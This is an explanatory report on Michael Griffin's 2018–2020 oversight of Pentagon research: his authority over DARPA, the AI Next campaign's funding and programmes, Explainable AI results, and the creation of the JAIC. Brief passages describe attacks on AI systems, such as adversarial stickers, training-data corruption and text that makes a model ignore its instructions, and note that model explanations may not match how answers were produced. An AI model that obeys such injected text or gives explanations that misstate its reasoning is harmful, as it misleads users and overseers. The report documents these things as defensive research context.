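# Michael Griffin's oversight of DARPA and Pentagon AI research, 2018–2020

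## Griffin's office and its authority over DARPA and the defense laboratories

Michael Griffin, an American engineer, was Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (R&E) from February 2018 to July 2020. The post made him chief technology officer of the US Department of Defense (now called the Department of War on official pages). The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays companies, universities and government laboratories to attempt high-risk research with possible military uses, reported to him. In September 2018, less than seven months after Griffin took office, DARPA announced AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion in new and existing programmes on artificial intelligence. Griffin's responsibility for the Pentagon's AI work in those years depends partly on what he had the power to order.

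Griffin had spent most of his career in or around government technology. In two hearings in April 2018, printed as the House Armed Services Committee's *Promoting DOD's Culture of Innovation* (2019) and the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Accelerating New Technologies to Meet Emerging Threats* (2020), he recalled starting in missile defense when the best available interceptor weighed a ton. He had worked for eleven years in research centers attached to the Department of Defense and to NASA, run a satellite-navigation company and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital firm, and served as NASA's administrator. He told the House committee on 17 April that he had held the new job for exactly eight weeks, which puts his start at 20 February. The department named an acting successor on 13 July 2020.

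### Why Congress created the post

Until 2018, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics oversaw both research and weapons buying. Section 901 of the 2017 defense authorization act, the yearly law in which Congress sets defense policy, split that office in two. Research and Engineering (R&E) took over research, prototypes and early testing, while Acquisition and Sustainment took over buying and upkeep.

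Congress was partly reviving a research post that the department had last had in the 1980s, according to *New DOD R&D Chief Outlines Vision for Jumpstarting Military Innovation* (Ambrose, 2018). Lawmakers brought it back because they thought the Pentagon was doing too little to stop the country's technological lead from eroding (Ambrose, 2018). Another worry was that the department had too little contact with leading-edge companies outside the traditional defense business (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The new under secretary ranked third in the department, a placement meant to speed up innovation and make officials more willing to take risks (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The lawmakers who settled the final text wanted the under secretary to "take risks, press the technology envelope" and have room to fail (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2024).

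Griffin made the same case to the Senate in engineering terms. He said the split was meant to create an organisation that could do advanced development before a weapon went into production, when mistakes cost little rather than being ruinous. Senators at the hearing repeatedly raised the "valley of death", the gap between a working research result and a funded programme that buys and fields it. Griffin had called that gap the department's hardest problem. But the reform left him poorly placed to close it, because he oversaw the research side while the sister office and the Army, Navy and Air Force held the money for production.

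### What he could order at DARPA

Under section 133a of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the R&E under secretary sets policy on, and supervises, all defense research and engineering. The under secretary is also the Secretary of Defense's principal adviser on these matters, as the Congressional Research Service noted in a February 2020 primer. The law makes these duties subject to the Secretary's direction, so the details of how this authority works are in the directives that charter each office.

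The Department of Defense's charter for Griffin's post, *Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (USD(R&E))* (2020), gives the under secretary "authority, direction, and control" over the heads of seven organisations outside his immediate staff. These include DARPA, the Missile Defense Agency and the Defense Innovation Unit, which deals with commercial technology firms. The charter took effect on 15 July 2020, just after Griffin left, but it is still a fair guide to his time because it combines responsibilities from earlier documents, including two memoranda of January and July 2018 that set up the office.

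The department did not define "authority, direction, and control" in the charter. The same words describe the Secretary's power over the under secretary, so they plainly mean a boss's power over a subordinate. The Department of Defense's directive *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)* (2013) gives more detail on what this meant in practice. DARPA's superiors could give its director further duties, and they recommended candidates for director to the Secretary, who made the choice. The director decided DARPA's investment priorities, prepared its yearly budget estimates and sent them to the department's comptroller, and authorised the allocation of money to projects.

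The 2013 text predates R&E, and the department issued another version in September 2017, so it shows the arrangement Griffin inherited but may not match the wording in force under him. Under a charter from the Department of Defense (2003), a lower-ranking research director already had authority, direction and control over DARPA's head. In 2013 the agency reported to the Secretary through an assistant secretary and then the acquisition under secretary. The 2018 reform removed a layer from this chain. Griffin had much the same formal authority over DARPA as his predecessors, but he held a higher rank and had a shorter reporting line to the Secretary.

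### The laboratories belonged to the services

Unlike DARPA, most of the defense laboratories are run by the Army, Navy and Air Force, with their own budgets and chains of command. A 2017 Defense Science Board study, which Senator Martin Heinrich quoted to Griffin, put the laboratories' staff at almost 40,000 scientists and engineers.

The Department of Defense gave the under secretary weaker authority over the defense laboratories than over DARPA. He is "chief steward and advocate" for the laboratories' buildings, people and skills. He assesses their quality, approves their experiments with personnel rules, and sets a yearly investment strategy for science and technology across the department. He can also identify work that runs counter to his plans for "potential resource reallocation", but someone else has to reallocate the resources. To assign a responsibility to an official in one of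 the services, he has to go through that service's secretary.

Griffin's counterpart, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, had more authority, at least on paper. The U.S. Code lets that under secretary direct the secretaries of the military departments on matters within the office's remit, but provides only an advisory role in programmes where a service's own acquisition executive makes the main decisions. The three R&E duties listed in the 2020 primer do not include a power to direct the secretaries.

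| Body | Griffin's formal position | Who controlled the money |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Direct superior of its director | The director, within DARPA's budget |
| Army, Navy and Air Force laboratories | Policy-setter, assessor and advocate | The services |
| Programmes in his own office | In charge | R&E |

### "The power to persuade"

Griffin described his powers as weaker than the law would suggest. At the House hearing, Representative Mike Rogers said Congress had given him broad and sweeping powers and asked how they were working out. Griffin replied that they were more like sweeping powers to offer advice, "more the power to persuade," and that he had little authority to control what the department did or did not do.

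Heinrich had seen some of this, and at the Senate hearing the next day he asked Griffin what he had meant and what authority he ought to have over the services' research. Griffin answered that he could direct neither funding nor programmes, which left his office "persuasive or advisory in nature". He wanted the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the civilian headquarters to which R&E belongs, to have authority like that of a company's vice president for programs. When a programme manager goes off track, he said, the vice president tells the manager to stop and do something else, "because I am the boss and I said so", but does not take over the programme or replace the manager. Griffin added that he had run two companies and had not run them "on the committee system".

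Griffin called himself an unabashed supporter of Congress's decision to return most programmes to the services, and he thought the Secretary's office was generally a poor place to run them. But he wanted control of their funding and overall direction, used collaboratively but with a final say. Heinrich agreed that Griffin should not be "meddling in the day-to-day management" and said he wanted to make sure that programmes followed the strategic direction Griffin set.

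Direction and management are harder to separate than this exchange suggested, though neither man discussed the difficulty. Someone who controls a programme's money can overrule its manager on almost anything, and a service secretary might well have thought the vice president was in effect running the programme.

Griffin's best-known example of his limited power also reveals little about R&E in particular, because the same constraint bound a four-star general. A few weeks before Griffin testified to the House Armed Services Committee, the general had asked him why he could not simply have some money to buy drones, let his people break a few, and work out a defense against swarms. Griffin told the committee that neither of them had the power to route money to that purpose. Representative Austin Scott pressed him on whether the obstacle was real or perceived, and asked to see the language that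 prohibited the spending. Griffin conceded that there was none, but officials presumed that they could not spend money on something unless Congress had authorised and appropriated it for that purpose. The constraint came from Congress's control of spending and the caution that this control encourages in officials.

Griffin was two months into the post and talking to the committees that write his powers into law, so he had good reason to dwell on what he lacked. In the same Senate session, he said that he fully intended to "establish the technical direction" for the department and that this meant more than recommending a path. He ended by telling the senators that they had given him a wonderful budget and good regulatory authorities. These statements make "the power to persuade" sound more like a bargaining position than a full description of the job, though I would not quite call them contradictions.

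### Where his office did act

Griffin's written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee after the hearing contain an exception to his claim that he could not direct funding. The department had requested $69.53 million for the 2019 budget year to develop high-energy lasers, and Heinrich asked who would run that budget line. Griffin replied that his own office would manage and execute it. The services kept their separate laser projects and would build and test the prototypes, with support from his office. He could therefore direct money that Congress had put in his office's budget but had to negotiate over the rest, even for a technology he had told the House he meant to "unify" across the department.

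Two disputes from 2019 went further because they concerned whole organisations. Griffin sought to move the Strategic Capabilities Office, which looked for new uses for existing weapons, from R&E's direct supervision into DARPA. But Congress removed the office from R&E in the 2020 defense authorization act, according to an unsigned encyclopedia entry, *Director of Defense Research and Engineering*. The entry is a weak source, but the July 2020 charter does not list the office among the organisations under the under secretary. Also in 2019, R&E declined to renew the contract that supported JASON, a group of academic scientists who had advised the government on defense since around 1960. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear warheads, stepped in to keep the group working.

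Griffin was able to start both disputes because he could do more than advise. He could try to reorganize the bodies under him and could withdraw money his office controlled, but in both cases someone outside his chain of command limited the result.

### Ageing laboratories and test ranges

Griffin had fewer ways to direct the laboratories, and his testimony about them reads mostly as advocacy. He called their scientists and engineers the core of the department's research and development, and wanted them to do more prototyping and experimentation outside established weapons programmes to find out sooner whether a technology was worth buying.

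In a written answer to Representative Jim Banks, Griffin told the House Armed Services Committee that the defense laboratories' "severely aging infrastructure" threatened the country's technological edge. The laboratories had to compete with other military construction projects for money and had "not fared well". They had made many upgrades through small construction projects, which they paid for under special authorities from Congress. Griffin promised to argue for proper funding, which he did not control, and to remove institutional barriers to the laboratories' use of those authorities.

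Test ranges had the same problem. Heinrich said that White Sands Missile Range, in his home state of New Mexico, had gone 18 years without a military construction project. Griffin said he could tell a similar story about more than 20 other test sites. He added that DARPA had "basically one wind tunnel" for hypersonic flight research, and it belonged to NASA. R&E had somewhat more means to help the ranges, because the Test Resource Management Center, which plans and invests in test facilities across the department, came under Griffin and had secured $350 million for new hypersonic testing technology on the ranges.

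That wind tunnel is one of the few specifics Griffin gave about DARPA at either hearing. Heinrich's question about authority concerned the services' research, and nobody asked how often Griffin overruled DARPA's director or whether he chose among the agency's programmes. The charters show that he could instruct the director, but they don't record any instructions he gave. A superior with a say in who holds the director's job can often get his way in an unrecorded conversation.

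## AI Next: what DARPA announced, funded and produced

Steven Walker, DARPA's director, announced AI Next on 7 September 2018 in his closing remarks at the agency's sixtieth-anniversary symposium. DARPA (2018) described it in a press release that day as a "multi-year investment of more than $2 billion in new and existing programs". Walker credited his deputy, Peter Highnam, with leading the effort, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*. Highnam had joined DARPA in February 2018, the same month Griffin took office, and had earlier run the intelligence agencies' high-risk research agency.

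DARPA did not name Griffin in the press release or on either of its web pages about the campaign. Highnam (2019) did not mention him either in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*, his prepared statement to a Senate subcommittee. Highnam wrote that this level of AI investment had been "years in the making" and called AI Next "simply a continuing part" of DARPA's historic work on AI. An agency seldom credits its director's boss in a press release, so the omission does not rule out a part for Griffin, but Highnam's account makes it harder to treat the campaign as anyone's new idea in 2018.

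### The three waves

DARPA divided the history of AI into three waves. In the first, engineers wrote an expert's knowledge as "if A, then B" rules. Highnam's example was tax-preparation software, which works well on its narrow task but needs people to write every rule by hand.

Second-wave systems, such as image classifiers, learn statistical patterns from large numbers of examples. In the hearing printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021), Highnam gave senators two examples of how such systems can fail. In the first, researchers had added faint visual noise to a photograph of a panda. People still saw a panda, but the classifier changed its answer to a gibbon, with high certainty. In the second, a small sticker on a stop sign led a trained system to classify the sign as a speed limit sign.

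The third wave was to consist of machines that recognise new situations and adapt to them. DARPA had no finished system of this kind. Its closest effort was Lifelong Learning Machines, a programme it announced in 2017 to build systems that keep learning while in use without losing what they learned before. By March 2019 its researchers had solved some problems in building and training a neural network that reproduces itself, but they were still far from building a machine that could adapt on a battlefield.

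DARPA listed four weaknesses of second-wave systems: they needed large amounts of good training data, did not adapt to changing conditions, came with few performance guarantees and could not explain their results to users. Walker added that the systems had to be trained for every eventuality, which he called "ultimately impossible".

### Five areas of work

One of the campaign's five areas was the department's own paperwork. DARPA wanted AI to help vet people for security clearances in a week and accredit software for operational use in a day. *AI Next Campaign*, DARPA's web page on the campaign, lists both processes without the deadlines. DARPA requested $24.1 million for 2020 to start a programme that included both tasks, according to its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019). In the first year, researchers would only study how officials assess trustworthiness and look for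 steps that needed less human involvement. The $24.1 million would also fund research on restoring movement to patients with damaged nervous systems.

Under robustness, DARPA set out to learn how and when AI systems fail, which it said was poorly understood. Its Assured Autonomy programme was developing ways to verify the safety of machines that learn, and monitors to detect when conditions no longer matched those in training. The third area, security, dealt with deliberate attacks such as the altered stop sign, the corruption of training data and break-ins to the software itself.

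DARPA's fourth area was efficiency, because computers at the front have limited electrical power and military data can be expensive to label. The agency reported running AI algorithms on analog hardware 1,000 times faster than on the best digital processors, with 1,000 times the power efficiency. It did not name the hardware or the task, so the figures are hard to judge. The last area was new algorithms, especially ones that could explain their actions or reason with common sense.

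### How an AI Exploration award worked

DARPA also wanted to try more ideas than its large programmes could hold. In July 2018, seven weeks before AI Next, it launched AI Exploration, a scheme of small, fast research awards (DARPA, *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts*, 2018). The agency copied the method from one of its own offices, which called it "Disruptioneering". Highnam told the senators that researchers normally waited six to nine months between a DARPA call for proposals and a contract. AI Exploration cut the wait to about three months.

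Under DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018), an award went through these steps:

1. DARPA published a topic and left it open for at least 30 days.
2. Researchers sent in an unclassified proposal covering two phases of work, with a price for each milestone.
3. DARPA chose among the proposals and aimed to sign agreements within 90 days of posting the topic. It used "other transactions", a type of agreement outside the normal federal purchasing rules, and supplied a model text in advance to shorten the negotiation.
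4. The winners spent roughly three to nine months on a feasibility study. DARPA paid fixed sums as they met each milestone.
5. If the results were good enough and money was available, DARPA could pay for a second phase of nine to fifteen months to build a proof of concept.

The two phases together could last up to about 18 months and cost up to $1 million, including any money the researchers contributed. DARPA did not plan to buy anything afterwards, but it could extend an agreement to develop a promising prototype or award a production contract to a team that had completed its project.

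The first topic was DARPA's *Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE)* (2018). DARPA wanted software that could read the code and papers behind a scientific model, such as a model of plant growth, then update the model and use it to answer questions. Proposals were due on 17 September 2018, and work was to start on 1 November. Each team could receive up to $300,000 for the first six months and $700,000 for the next twelve. Each team had to deliver a first release of code in month 5 and give a live demonstration on a real system in month 15.

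By March 2019 DARPA had run six such calls and invested about $45 million. Each award was worth no more than $1 million, which implies at least 45 awards. DARPA called the scheme a key component of AI Next, but it was a small part of the funding. The agency renewed it in August 2019 and later issued another announcement for new calls.

### How much of the $2 billion was new

DARPA's press release gave no end date for the campaign, but Walker spoke of a "five-year, almost $2 billion plan", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. DARPA's own statements differ on whether the total was slightly above or slightly below $2 billion. Over five years, $2 billion is $400 million a year, close to the $409 million that DARPA requested for AI research in the 2020 budget year, according to Inside Defense. That request was roughly one-ninth of the agency's budget, which was then about $3.5 billion.

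The budget documents point to an increase much smaller than $2 billion, but some readers took the whole sum to be new money. *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency to Invest $2 Billion in Artificial Intelligence*, an item from the mechanical engineers' society ASME, described it as going "towards new programs".

DARPA's main applied-research project on AI appears in two successive budget requests. The first, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018), was written seven months before AI Next, and the second six months after. Both give planned spending for later years, so the difference between them is a rough measure of what changed.

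| Budget year | Plan in February 2018 | Plan in March 2019 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $91 million | $161 million | $70 million |
| 2021 | $82 million | $167 million | $85 million |
| 2022 | $90 million | $170 million | $80 million |
| 2023 | $90 million | $182 million | $92 million |

DARPA also renamed the project, from "Language Understanding and Symbiotic Automation" to "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis". Most of the project's growth was new to its budget line, rather than money moved from the line's two other projects and relabelled as AI, since the line as a whole rose by $66 million over the earlier plan for 2020. DARPA attributed the rise to new AI programmes. Three programmes due to start in 2020 accounted for $64 million of the project's $161 million, and the other 60% went to programmes already under way.

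The extra $70 million was about a sixth of the $409 million that DARPA requested for AI that year. A broader estimate also counts the agency's budget line for basic research in mathematics and computer science, which DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) put at $189 million in 2019 and $221 million in 2020. Together, the two lines grew by about $96 million in a year, or just under a quarter of the $409 million. That share probably overstates the new AI money in these two lines, since the second pays for much besides AI, although other parts of DARPA's budget may also include new AI money. On these figures, perhaps a fifth of the campaign's money in 2020 was new, and DARPA would have spent most of the rest on AI anyway.

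*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, found that totals for military AI research depend on what counts as AI. Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* asked whether federal agencies were inflating their AI figures to attract funding.

### Fifty programmes or eighty

In September 2018 DARPA had more than 20 programmes trying to advance AI and more than 60 that applied it to other problems, such as sharing radio frequencies or finding software flaws. Together these are the 80 AI-related programmes, out of 250 in the agency, that Walker mentioned in his speech. Highnam's "about one-third" of all programmes refers to the same 80.

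DARPA's web page *AI Next* puts the campaign at "some 50 new and existing programs". DARPA probably counted the 20 or so programmes that advanced AI and about half of those that applied it. Defense One's *DARPA kicks off $2B AI initiative* supports this reading, because it lists a programme on machine learning for radio systems as part of the campaign, alongside research on explanation. But this reading conflicts with Walker's statement that the plan covered all of DARPA's AI investments, which would mean 80 programmes. DARPA may never have defined exactly which programmes belonged to the campaign.

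### Explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) has the fullest published results of any part of the campaign. DARPA conceived the programme in 2015 and called for proposals in August 2016, so it was well under way before AI Next absorbed it. Its cost rose from $17 million in 2018 to a requested $26 million in 2020.

The Explainable AI (XAI) program aimed to help people who rely on an AI system, such as an intelligence analyst reading its recommendations, understand when to trust it. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports that eleven teams built systems that could explain their outputs, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled the evaluation. Some teams designed models simple enough to inspect. Others trained deep neural networks to produce explanations alongside their answers, or fitted a simpler model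 to imitate an opaque one.

About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, some 1,900 of them under a researcher's supervision. The teams found some evidence that training a system to give explanations can improve its performance, because the explanations give it extra information to learn from. DARPA had expected the most accurate systems to be the hardest to explain. The psychology team could not turn its theories into a working computational model, and the evaluators gave up on a common set of test problems. Gunning and colleagues concluded that no single method suits all users and that researchers still needed better ways to measure whether an explanation works. All four had worked on the programme, two of them as its managers, so their frankness about the failures is more convincing than their praise for its influence.

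*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) shows why explaining an AI agent's behavior was so difficult. The researchers trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent regularly finished most or all of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies on purpose. The researchers wanted to explain each move by asking what the agent would have done if, say, an enemy had not been there, but the answers made no sense.

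After a long search for errors in their explanation software, the researchers tested the agent itself by removing enemies, marking parts of the board as already visited and moving the player to other positions. The agent's score collapsed each time, even when the change made the game no harder. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule to explain.

More varied training helped. In CoinRun, a game with many different levels, one learning method coped with 90% of new levels after training on 10,000 variants, compared with 80% for the method used in Amidar. In a final study, the team paired people with an AI helper in the strategy game StarCraft II, where players had to decide when to hand over some of their troops. Players who received explanations judged the helper's strengths and weaknesses better and scored higher. The team found no evidence of a significant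 improvement among players who didn't receive them. This is a better test than asking people whether they liked an explanation, but it comes from the team that built the explanation software and covers only one small game.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used an AI assistant to teach chess concepts and found that most explanations raise users' satisfaction whether or not they are correct. An army that tested systems with satisfaction surveys could therefore trust one because its mistakes came with satisfying explanations.

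### The third-wave thesis in 2026

In his 2019 statement, Highnam wrote that the real breakthrough for AI would not come until machines acquired common sense. DARPA had launched a program called Machine Common Sense in October 2018, which took two approaches. In one, researchers would build models that learn about objects, places and other agents as infants do, and compare the models with milestones from child psychology. In the other, they would build a store of common-sense knowledge by reading the Web, then test it on questions from the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation in Seattle.

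The second approach was closer to what later worked, although hardly anyone now builds such a store. Companies trained large language models to predict text, much of it from the Web, and the models picked up a great deal of everyday knowledge. By 2026 they answer most common-sense questions well, follow instructions for tasks they were not specifically trained on, and carry out long software tasks. In DARPA's terms this is still second-wave technology, since the models learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of data. Walker was therefore too pessimistic about how far training could reach, because models can handle many situations that their training did not cover.

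DARPA had defined the third wave by what machines would do, and a model that adjusts to the context of a conversation arguably does some of this. That defends DARPA's goal better than its forecast that reaching the goal would require new theories.

Progress on the four weaknesses from 2018 has been uneven. Users can now adapt a model with a few examples or a written instruction, where they once needed thousands of labelled cases. But the original training takes far more data than before, and the model does not permanently learn from an instruction. Lasting learning during use, the aim of Lifelong Learning Machines, is still unsolved.

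Large models can also explain their answers fluently on request, which second-wave systems in 2018 could not. These explanations may not match the process that produced the answers, so the main difficulty is now checking explanations rather than getting them. There has been less progress on guarantees. Developers can measure how often a model fails in tests, but they cannot guarantee how it will behave on every new input. Attackers have moved from putting stickers on road signs to writing text that makes a model ignore its instructions. DARPA's work on robustness and security has therefore held up better than its prediction that statistical learning would reach its limits.

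DARPA now marks AI Next as complete, and neither of its campaign pages includes an overall assessment of the results. The retrospective on XAI covers only that programme. In 2023 the agency continued themes from AI Next by starting AI Forward, an initiative on trustworthy AI for national security, and the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that find and repair software flaws.

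### Who started the programmes

Griffin could not have originated all of this work. XAI and Lifelong Learning Machines both began before he took office, and DARPA had also planned new AI programmes for 2019 in its budget request dated February 2018, the month he arrived. AI Exploration, Machine Common Sense and the larger budget request for 2020 all came during his tenure, and he may have encouraged, demanded or simply allowed them.

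DARPA's budget documents list each programme's purpose and cost but not who requested it. They do show that Congress added $25 million to DARPA's main applied AI project for 2019, more than a quarter of the project's total that year.

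## How the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center went to the chief information officer

While DARPA was preparing AI Next, the Pentagon was planning an office to put AI to use across the department. In April 2018 Griffin appeared to expect the office to report to him. Ten weeks later the department placed it under the chief information officer (CIO), who is responsible for networks, computing and data.

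The idea for the center came from the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon's leaders, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In October 2016 the board recommended a central organization "to propel applied research" in AI and machine learning, according to GovAI's *JAIC*. Schmidt told the House Armed Services Committee in April 2018 that this proposal had gained more traction than any of the board's others. He wanted the department to set up the center with one or more universities.

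### What Griffin claimed in April

Defense Secretary Jim Mattis told the House committee on 12 April that the department was "looking at a joint office" to concentrate its AI work, Defense Daily reported. Griffin was firmer the next day at a public event, the record of which the Hudson Institute published as *Regaining the Strategic Advantage in an Age of Great Power Competition*. He said the department was creating a joint AI center that would include parts of the intelligence agencies. His organisation was responsible for studying how to structure it, where to put it and who should head it.

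FedScoop's *Pentagon launching joint office focused on artificial intelligence* (2018) reported that Griffin's office was creating the center. This goes further than the transcript, in which Griffin described a study of the options and said he had no answer yet.

On 17 April Griffin told the House committee that the department would establish the center and added, "that, I believe, comes under my area". He then listed the center's leadership among the questions his staff were working on that week. He may have meant that the center would belong to R&E, or only that R&E was responsible for planning it, but nobody had formally assigned him the center.

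Griffin also told the committee that the department had 592 AI-related projects, a number he had heard in a briefing and could not verify. He thought they needed more focus. The next day he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the projects ranged from basic research to tools that troops could use almost immediately, and that only some of them belonged in the new center.

At the House hearing, Griffin had mentioned that a new CIO would soon arrive from the financial industry. He described this as good news for cybersecurity and did not connect the new CIO with AI.

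### The June memorandum

Dana Deasy, the Pentagon's new chief information officer, had run technology at JPMorgan Chase, with a budget of more than $9 billion and over 40,000 staff. On 27 June 2018, a few weeks after Deasy arrived at the Pentagon, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed a memorandum directing him to establish the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The center's director would report to Deasy, according to MeriTalk.

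Shanahan gave Deasy 30 days to consult the rest of the department and propose a first set of projects, and 90 days to start work on them. The set already included Project Maven, which used machine learning to analyse drone video. Google was withdrawing from Maven after its employees protested. The armed services and defense agencies would have to coordinate with the CIO on any AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year.

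Griffin's role was much vaguer. Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018) quoted the memo, under which he would "continue to promote development of new AI technologies, systems, and concepts". Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, told the outlet that Griffin's role was not yet clear and that the Pentagon would have to work it out over time.

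Neither Breaking Defense, which published the memo, nor Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported a reason for choosing Deasy over Griffin. Military Times did note that the center was the second major project Deasy had received, after JEDI, a large contract for cloud computing (renting computing power and storage over a network).

Military Times also suggested that the $15 million threshold reflected Griffin's doubts about moving all 592 projects into one place. This was a weak inference by the reporter, because the threshold selected projects by cost, not by whether they would benefit from a shared center.

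### Data or research

The center's purpose had changed since the board proposed it. The board had asked for an applied research organisation, which would have fitted easily into R&E. Shanahan asked Deasy for one that would deliver AI faster, spread it across the department and coordinate existing work. Griffin had told the Hudson audience that his job was not the F-35, the military's newest fighter jet, but "what comes after F-35". An office meant to deliver tools within months suited him less naturally. This may have influenced Shanahan, though that is an inference from the two job descriptions.

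Deasy made the fullest case for putting the center under the CIO, though only after he had been given charge of it. In *Department of Defense's Artificial Intelligence Structure, Investments, and Applications*, his prepared statement to a House subcommittee in December, Deasy (2018) called AI and the move to cloud computing "mutually dependent undertakings". Machine learning needs large amounts of data, storage and computing power. If every project had to obtain its own, the department would pay for the same groundwork many times. The JAIC would build a common stock of data, software tools and standards, and each new project would add to it.

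Schmidt had raised a related problem in April, though he did not say who should run the center. Much of the department's data, he said, was either not stored or sat in old systems that nobody still understood. A research office could therefore write excellent algorithms and have no data to train them on.

Deasy, the CIO, did not fully control the data either. The department's new chief data officer worked for the chief management officer, and Deasy had to work with both to identify reliable sources. When Representative James Langevin asked how the department made sure it owned the data collected under its authority, Deasy replied that it was too early to say for the JAIC and that he would have to settle such questions case by case. He predicted that the center would face data problems "over and over again" as it built its first applications.

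R&E's strongest claim to the center was technical. Lisa Porter, Griffin's deputy, told the same subcommittee that an algorithm trained on internet pictures usually does worse on drone or satellite images, and that a system tuned for a commercial market may not work well in a military one. The department needed someone who could recognise these failures before it bought a tool and distributed it. R&E also oversaw DARPA and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), so it could follow new work in both government research and industry.

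The CIO was therefore the better choice to oversee the center if officials expected the algorithms to be good enough but the department to be unable to supply the data and computing to run them, while technologists were the better choice if the algorithms were still unreliable. Porter and Deasy described both problems in December, and neither argued that the center was under the wrong office.

### How the two offices divided the work

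The House Armed Services Committee (2019) printed the December hearing under the same title as Deasy's statement. Porter told members that she and Deasy thought of AI work in terms of the near, middle and long term:

| Period | Organisation | Reported to | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near term | JAIC | CIO | Put working tools into use and spread them |
| Next 12 to 24 months | DIU | R&E | Find commercial products and test them on a small scale |
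| Longer term | DARPA | R&E | Attempt research that companies would not pay for |

R&E was supposed to tell the JAIC about promising research, and the JAIC was supposed to send back data, users' complaints and evidence of where tools failed. As an example, Porter said the JAIC would learn which measures of performance mattered to troops and how to prepare data more efficiently, while DARPA worked on algorithms that needed less data.

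Deasy said the JAIC needed "a maniacal focus on the here and now". If a DARPA idea didn't work in the field, the center would drop it and tell DARPA. If it nearly worked, the two organizations would adjust it together. He wrote that he, Griffin and Porter shared a vision of this arrangement.

The plan, though reasonable in principle, split responsibility between two offices at the point where research has to become a usable product, the "valley of death" senators had raised with Griffin in April. Griffin could tell DIU and DARPA to prepare work for the JAIC, but he could not make the JAIC take it, and Deasy could not tell DARPA what to research. If they disagreed, they would have to negotiate or go to the deputy secretary.

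R&E also had a senior post for AI, whose holder would have been an obvious counterpart for the JAIC, but the post was vacant in March 2019, six months after DARPA announced AI Next. Jill Crisman, a roboticist, later filled it.

### What the $15 million rule allowed

Deasy told Congress that the JAIC would coordinate projects above the threshold but would not control how the services ran them or spent their money. It could press the services to use common tools, manage data properly and test their systems thoroughly, and it would take on a larger role "over time, when properly resourced". Breaking Defense described a stronger role, with oversight of almost all the department's AI work.

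Deasy was thus in much the same position as Griffin, who had complained in April that he could only persuade. The JAIC could at least offer the services help in return. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, an Air Force officer unrelated to Patrick Shanahan, had led Project Maven and took over the center at the start of 2019. His statement to senators that March, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Shanahan, 2019), listed funding, shared software, cloud computing and contacts in industry among the ways the JAIC would help the services with their own projects.

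The center was small for this task, with about 30 people in December 2018, ten of them skilled specialists on loan from the services. Deasy planned to pair these specialists with experienced data scientists, then send them back to their services to share what they had learned. He also planned branches near universities, which partly met Schmidt's wish for an academic connection.

Nobody seems to have treated the 592 projects as a definitive list of what the JAIC should coordinate. When Representative Elise Stefanik asked Deasy how he would bring the department's hundreds of AI projects into the center, he replied that some were closer to ordinary business analytics than to machine learning. The number had given Congress the impression that the work was scattered, but it was a poor measure of how much AI the department had.

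### From DIU to the JAIC: predictive maintenance

The JAIC started with four areas of work: analysing surveillance video, responding to natural disasters, detecting intruders on military networks, and predictive maintenance. Predictive maintenance is the clearest example of how a project could pass from R&E to the CIO.

Predictive maintenance means using records and sensor data to estimate when a part will fail, so that mechanics can replace it before it grounds the aircraft. DIU found commercial products that did this and tested them on some Air Force and Army equipment, and Deasy called the results promising. DIU then passed the products and what it had learned to the JAIC, which was to make them work on a larger scale.

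The JAIC chose the H-60 family of helicopters, flown by the Army and its special operations units, as its first case. Deasy said it did so because there was enough data to train the algorithms, the savings would be easy to measure, and Mattis had ordered the services to keep more of their equipment ready for use. The Army's own AI task force worked with the JAIC on the project. If the software worked on the H-60, the center would move on to other aircraft and vehicles, again with DIU's help.

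This was a sensible first project but an easy test of the arrangement, because the software came from companies that already had products and nobody had to turn a DARPA experiment into a tool for mechanics. Jack Shanahan described the project to senators in March 2019 in almost the same words Deasy had used three months earlier, and he reported no results from the helicopters. He said the center would also look for DARPA technology that was ready to field, but he named none.

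### What outside reviewers found

In December 2018 the JAIC hired RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to help assess the department's AI work. By March 2019 RAND had collected initial data from across the department and was preparing to interview companies. It also interviewed officials and academics, and published its findings in December 2019 as *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*.

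RAND's researchers concluded that the department had told the JAIC to spread AI without giving it enough authority, enough knowledge of what others were doing or a firm commitment of resources. The JAIC had paid for the study and stood to gain from a finding that it needed more power, but Deasy's account of the $15 million rule also supports their conclusion.

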